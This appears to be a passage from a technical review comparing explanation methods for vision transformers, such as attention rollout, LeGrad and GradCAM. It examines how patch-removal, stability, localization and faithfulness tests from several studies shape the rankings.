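A network accepts only complete images, so a perturbation test must fill in each removed patch with something. The resulting image is often unlike anything in the network's training data, and that difference, rather than the missing evidence, may change the prediction.

The three-token network shows that the choice of replacement can determine which patch appears more important. Patch P has the value 1 and patch Q has the value 2. The output starts at 3.42, and the table gives how much it drops when one patch is removed. The first three rows keep the attention weights fixed.

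| How the test removes the patch | Drop for P | Drop for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 0 | 1.22 | 2.20 |
| Replace it with 1.5, the average patch | −0.61 | 0.55 |
| Replace it with −10 | 13.42 | 13.20 |
| Hide it from attention | 0.66 | 1.34 |

Replacing a patch with 0 reproduces the true contributions. Replacing it with the average makes P appear to lower the output, because P is below average. Replacing it with −10 ranks P first by a small margin. A value this extreme makes the patches' own contents almost irrelevant, so the test in effect measures sensitivity and would favour a heatmap that ranks P first.

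The last row uses attention masking, which prevents every token from attending to the patch and divides its attention weight among the others. A ViT can do this because it works on a sequence of tokens and doesn't need a full grid. Q again ranks first, but both drops are smaller than the contributions because the remaining patch receives more attention.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans, using a classifier built on a pretrained ViT. The table gives the area under the confidence curve when the highest-ranked patches are removed first, so lower is better. "Black" is ten standard deviations below the average intensity, darker than anything in the test images, and "white" is ten above.

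| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient version of rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When the test blacks out patches, the methods' scores barely differ from those of a random order. The model's confidence drops whichever patches turn black, probably because the images look so unnatural. Attention masking separates the methods from chance much better, and Poolpol and colleagues recommend it as the most principled choice. Masking doesn't completely remove the objection, since a model trained on full images may also respond unusually to missing tokens.

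Jia and colleagues found a similar dependence in their tests on wafer maps. When they blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's area on the ViT rose from 0.22 to 0.69, and ResNet with GradCAM became the best pairing at 0.56. They suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves part of it visible, which penalizes a heatmap that locates the defect precisely. They didn't report results for blurring pixels in random order, so it is unclear whether rollout still beat chance.

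Computer-generated images offer a cleaner solution. FunnyBirds is a collection of artificial birds whose parts researchers can delete before they render the picture, so the altered image still looks like the others. Bousselham and colleagues used it to test a ViT-B/16. The scores run up to 1:

| Property tested | Rollout | LeGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks single parts by the effect of deleting them | 0.76 | 0.77 |
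| Identifies parts whose removal changes the prediction | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Identifies parts that are enough to keep the prediction | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Ignores irrelevant background objects | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Changes correctly with the class | 0 | 0.97 |

LeGrad and rollout are nearly equal at ranking single parts. LeGrad's clearest advantages are that it ignores the background and responds to the class. The results on photographs show the same weaknesses in rollout, but these scores suggest that the two methods may differ only modestly at finding important regions on some models. Artificial birds are much simpler than photographs, so the scores may not hold for photographs.

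### How much comes from knowing the class

Tests that measure one particular class put rollout at a disadvantage, and Poolpol and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the quality of the method. For each gradient method, they built a version that ignores the class by averaging the heatmaps for all three diagnoses. They then repeated the test with attention masking, along with an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked patches first.

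| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient version of rollout, class-specific | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient version of rollout, averaged over classes | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| GradCAM, class-specific | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| GradCAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |

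The gradient version of rollout clearly beats plain rollout when it is given the class. When averaged over the classes, it does about as well as plain rollout in the deletion test and slightly worse in the insertion test. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from information about the class rather than from how they explain the model.

The averaging may exaggerate this effect. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which count evidence against a diagnosis as evidence for it. GradCAM's score in the deletion test falls almost to the random score, so the change may have damaged the method as well as removing class information. The classifier was also right in only 57% of the 116 test cases.

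LeGrad adapts its explanation to the class, which is an advantage for someone who asks why a model chose a particular class. But that doesn't show that tracing attention through the layers is a mistake. Testing this would require a version of LeGrad that ignores the class, or a tracing method, such as relevance propagation, that takes the class into account.

### A stable map in the wrong place

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues tested several properties of each method on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16:

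| Method | Change under noise (lower is better) | Brightest pixel inside the object's box | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.090 | 0.64 | −0.023 |
| RISE | 0.186 | 0.73 | −0.006 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | 0.83 | −0.009 |
| GradCAM | 1.939 | 0.93 | −0.001 |

Rollout is the most stable of the 13 methods. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to its nearly flat maps, which have little in them that could change, so its stability isn't evidence that it is accurate. Rollout scores 0.13 on a measure of how concentrated a heatmap is, while AttnLRP scores 0.69.

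The stability figures can change a lot when a test is repeated. When Nishankar and colleagues reran the GradCAM test on 100 images with different code, its average change fell from 1.94 to 0.27. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. GradCAM is still less stable than rollout, but by a factor of 3 instead of 22.

Some stability tests penalize accurate heatmaps. Jia and colleagues rotated and shifted the wafer maps slightly, then compared the new heatmap with the old one pixel by pixel. A heatmap that follows a defect to its new position therefore scores lower than one that always highlights the same corner.

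The localization test checks whether a heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Rollout succeeds for 64% of the images, barely more than the 61% for a random point, which does well because the boxes are large and usually central. The test ignores the rest of the map, so one bright background patch is enough to fail an image. Nishankar and colleagues avoided both problems by also measuring how much of a heatmap's total weight falls inside the object's exact outline, but they did not do this for rollout.

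The tests use the absolute value of every score, which may also affect the comparison with AttnLRP. AttnLRP gives negative scores to evidence against a class, so taking absolute values makes that evidence look like support. Rollout's scores don't change, because none of them are negative.

The faithfulness correlation is meant to measure whether pixels with higher scores have more influence on the prediction. It removes 224 random pixels at a time, repeats this 20 times per image, and correlates the heatmap's total score for each set with the drop in the output. The averages for all methods and networks lie between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test detected no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57). The test excludes rollout and AttnLRP, which have results for only one network.

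The design helps explain these weak results. Each set's 224 pixels are only 0.4% of the image and are scattered across it, so all the sets have similar total scores and removing any one of them changes little. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs also has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The reported values for single images vary by 0.22 to 0.25, very close to what chance alone would produce.

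On a related measure, the faithfulness estimate, rollout ranks last of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16, with a score of −0.12. But GradCAM scores 0.23 on one network and −0.09 on another by the same measure. The differences between methods are also no longer statistically significant once Nishankar and colleagues correct for testing several measures.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) had already raised this concern in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They found that common measures often fail to separate advanced explanation methods from random scores. Their alternative, SaCo, groups the pixels by heatmap score and measures how much removing each group affects the prediction. It then compares the groups in pairs. A pair counts in the heatmap's favour if the group with the higher score has more effect, and against it otherwise. Pairs with a larger difference in score count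 more.

SaCo thus tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order, while a deletion curve tests only the order. By this measure, using gradients and combining several layers each made attention-based explanations more faithful. SaCo still has to fill in the removed pixels, so it doesn't solve the problem of unnatural images.

### Whether tracing beats a single layer

The fairest test of tracing alone compares rollout with last-layer attention, since both use only attention weights and neither depends on the class being explained. Three research groups ran this comparison on ViTs. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two areas in the tests by Bousselham and colleagues, and a larger gap is better. For deletion, a lower score is better.

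| Network | Measure | Last-layer attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Gap | 26.7 | 21.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Gap | 23.7 | 11.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Gap | 25.2 | 16.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | Gap | 25.3 | −10.3 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | Gap | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| Small ViT, wafer maps | Deletion | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Small ViT, product photographs | Deletion | 0.86 | 0.77 |
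| ViT-based MRI classifier | Deletion | 0.407 | 0.413 |

Rollout wins on the ImageNet classifier and on both of Jia's datasets, loses on every OpenCLIP model, and ties on the MRI scans. The kind of training seems to matter more than the number of layers, since rollout loses on the 12-layer OpenCLIP model and wins on the 12-layer ImageNet classifier. High-norm tokens might account for part of this, but OpenCLIP also differs from the other models in its data and training objective. Anyone using rollout on a particular ViT should first test it on that model against last-layer attention and a random order.

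Bousselham and colleagues had no reason to favour rollout over raw attention, and their finding for the ImageNet classifier agrees with Jia's. Their scores for LeGrad need more caution because it is their own method. They searched for the best layer for GradCAM but report no similar search over rollout's settings, although its results can depend on the residual share and on how it combines heads.

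The 2026 studies by Jia, Nishankar, Poolpol and their colleagues all include rollout, but none tests LeGrad. They confirm some of rollout's weaknesses, such as diffuse maps that don't change with the class, but they don't show that LeGrad does better. All the direct comparisons of the two methods given above come from LeGrad's own developers. An independent comparison would need to run both methods on the same models, with attention masking as well as pixel replacement. It would also need to include cases like the cut-off patch in the three-token network, which LeGrad scores highly even though the model never used it.
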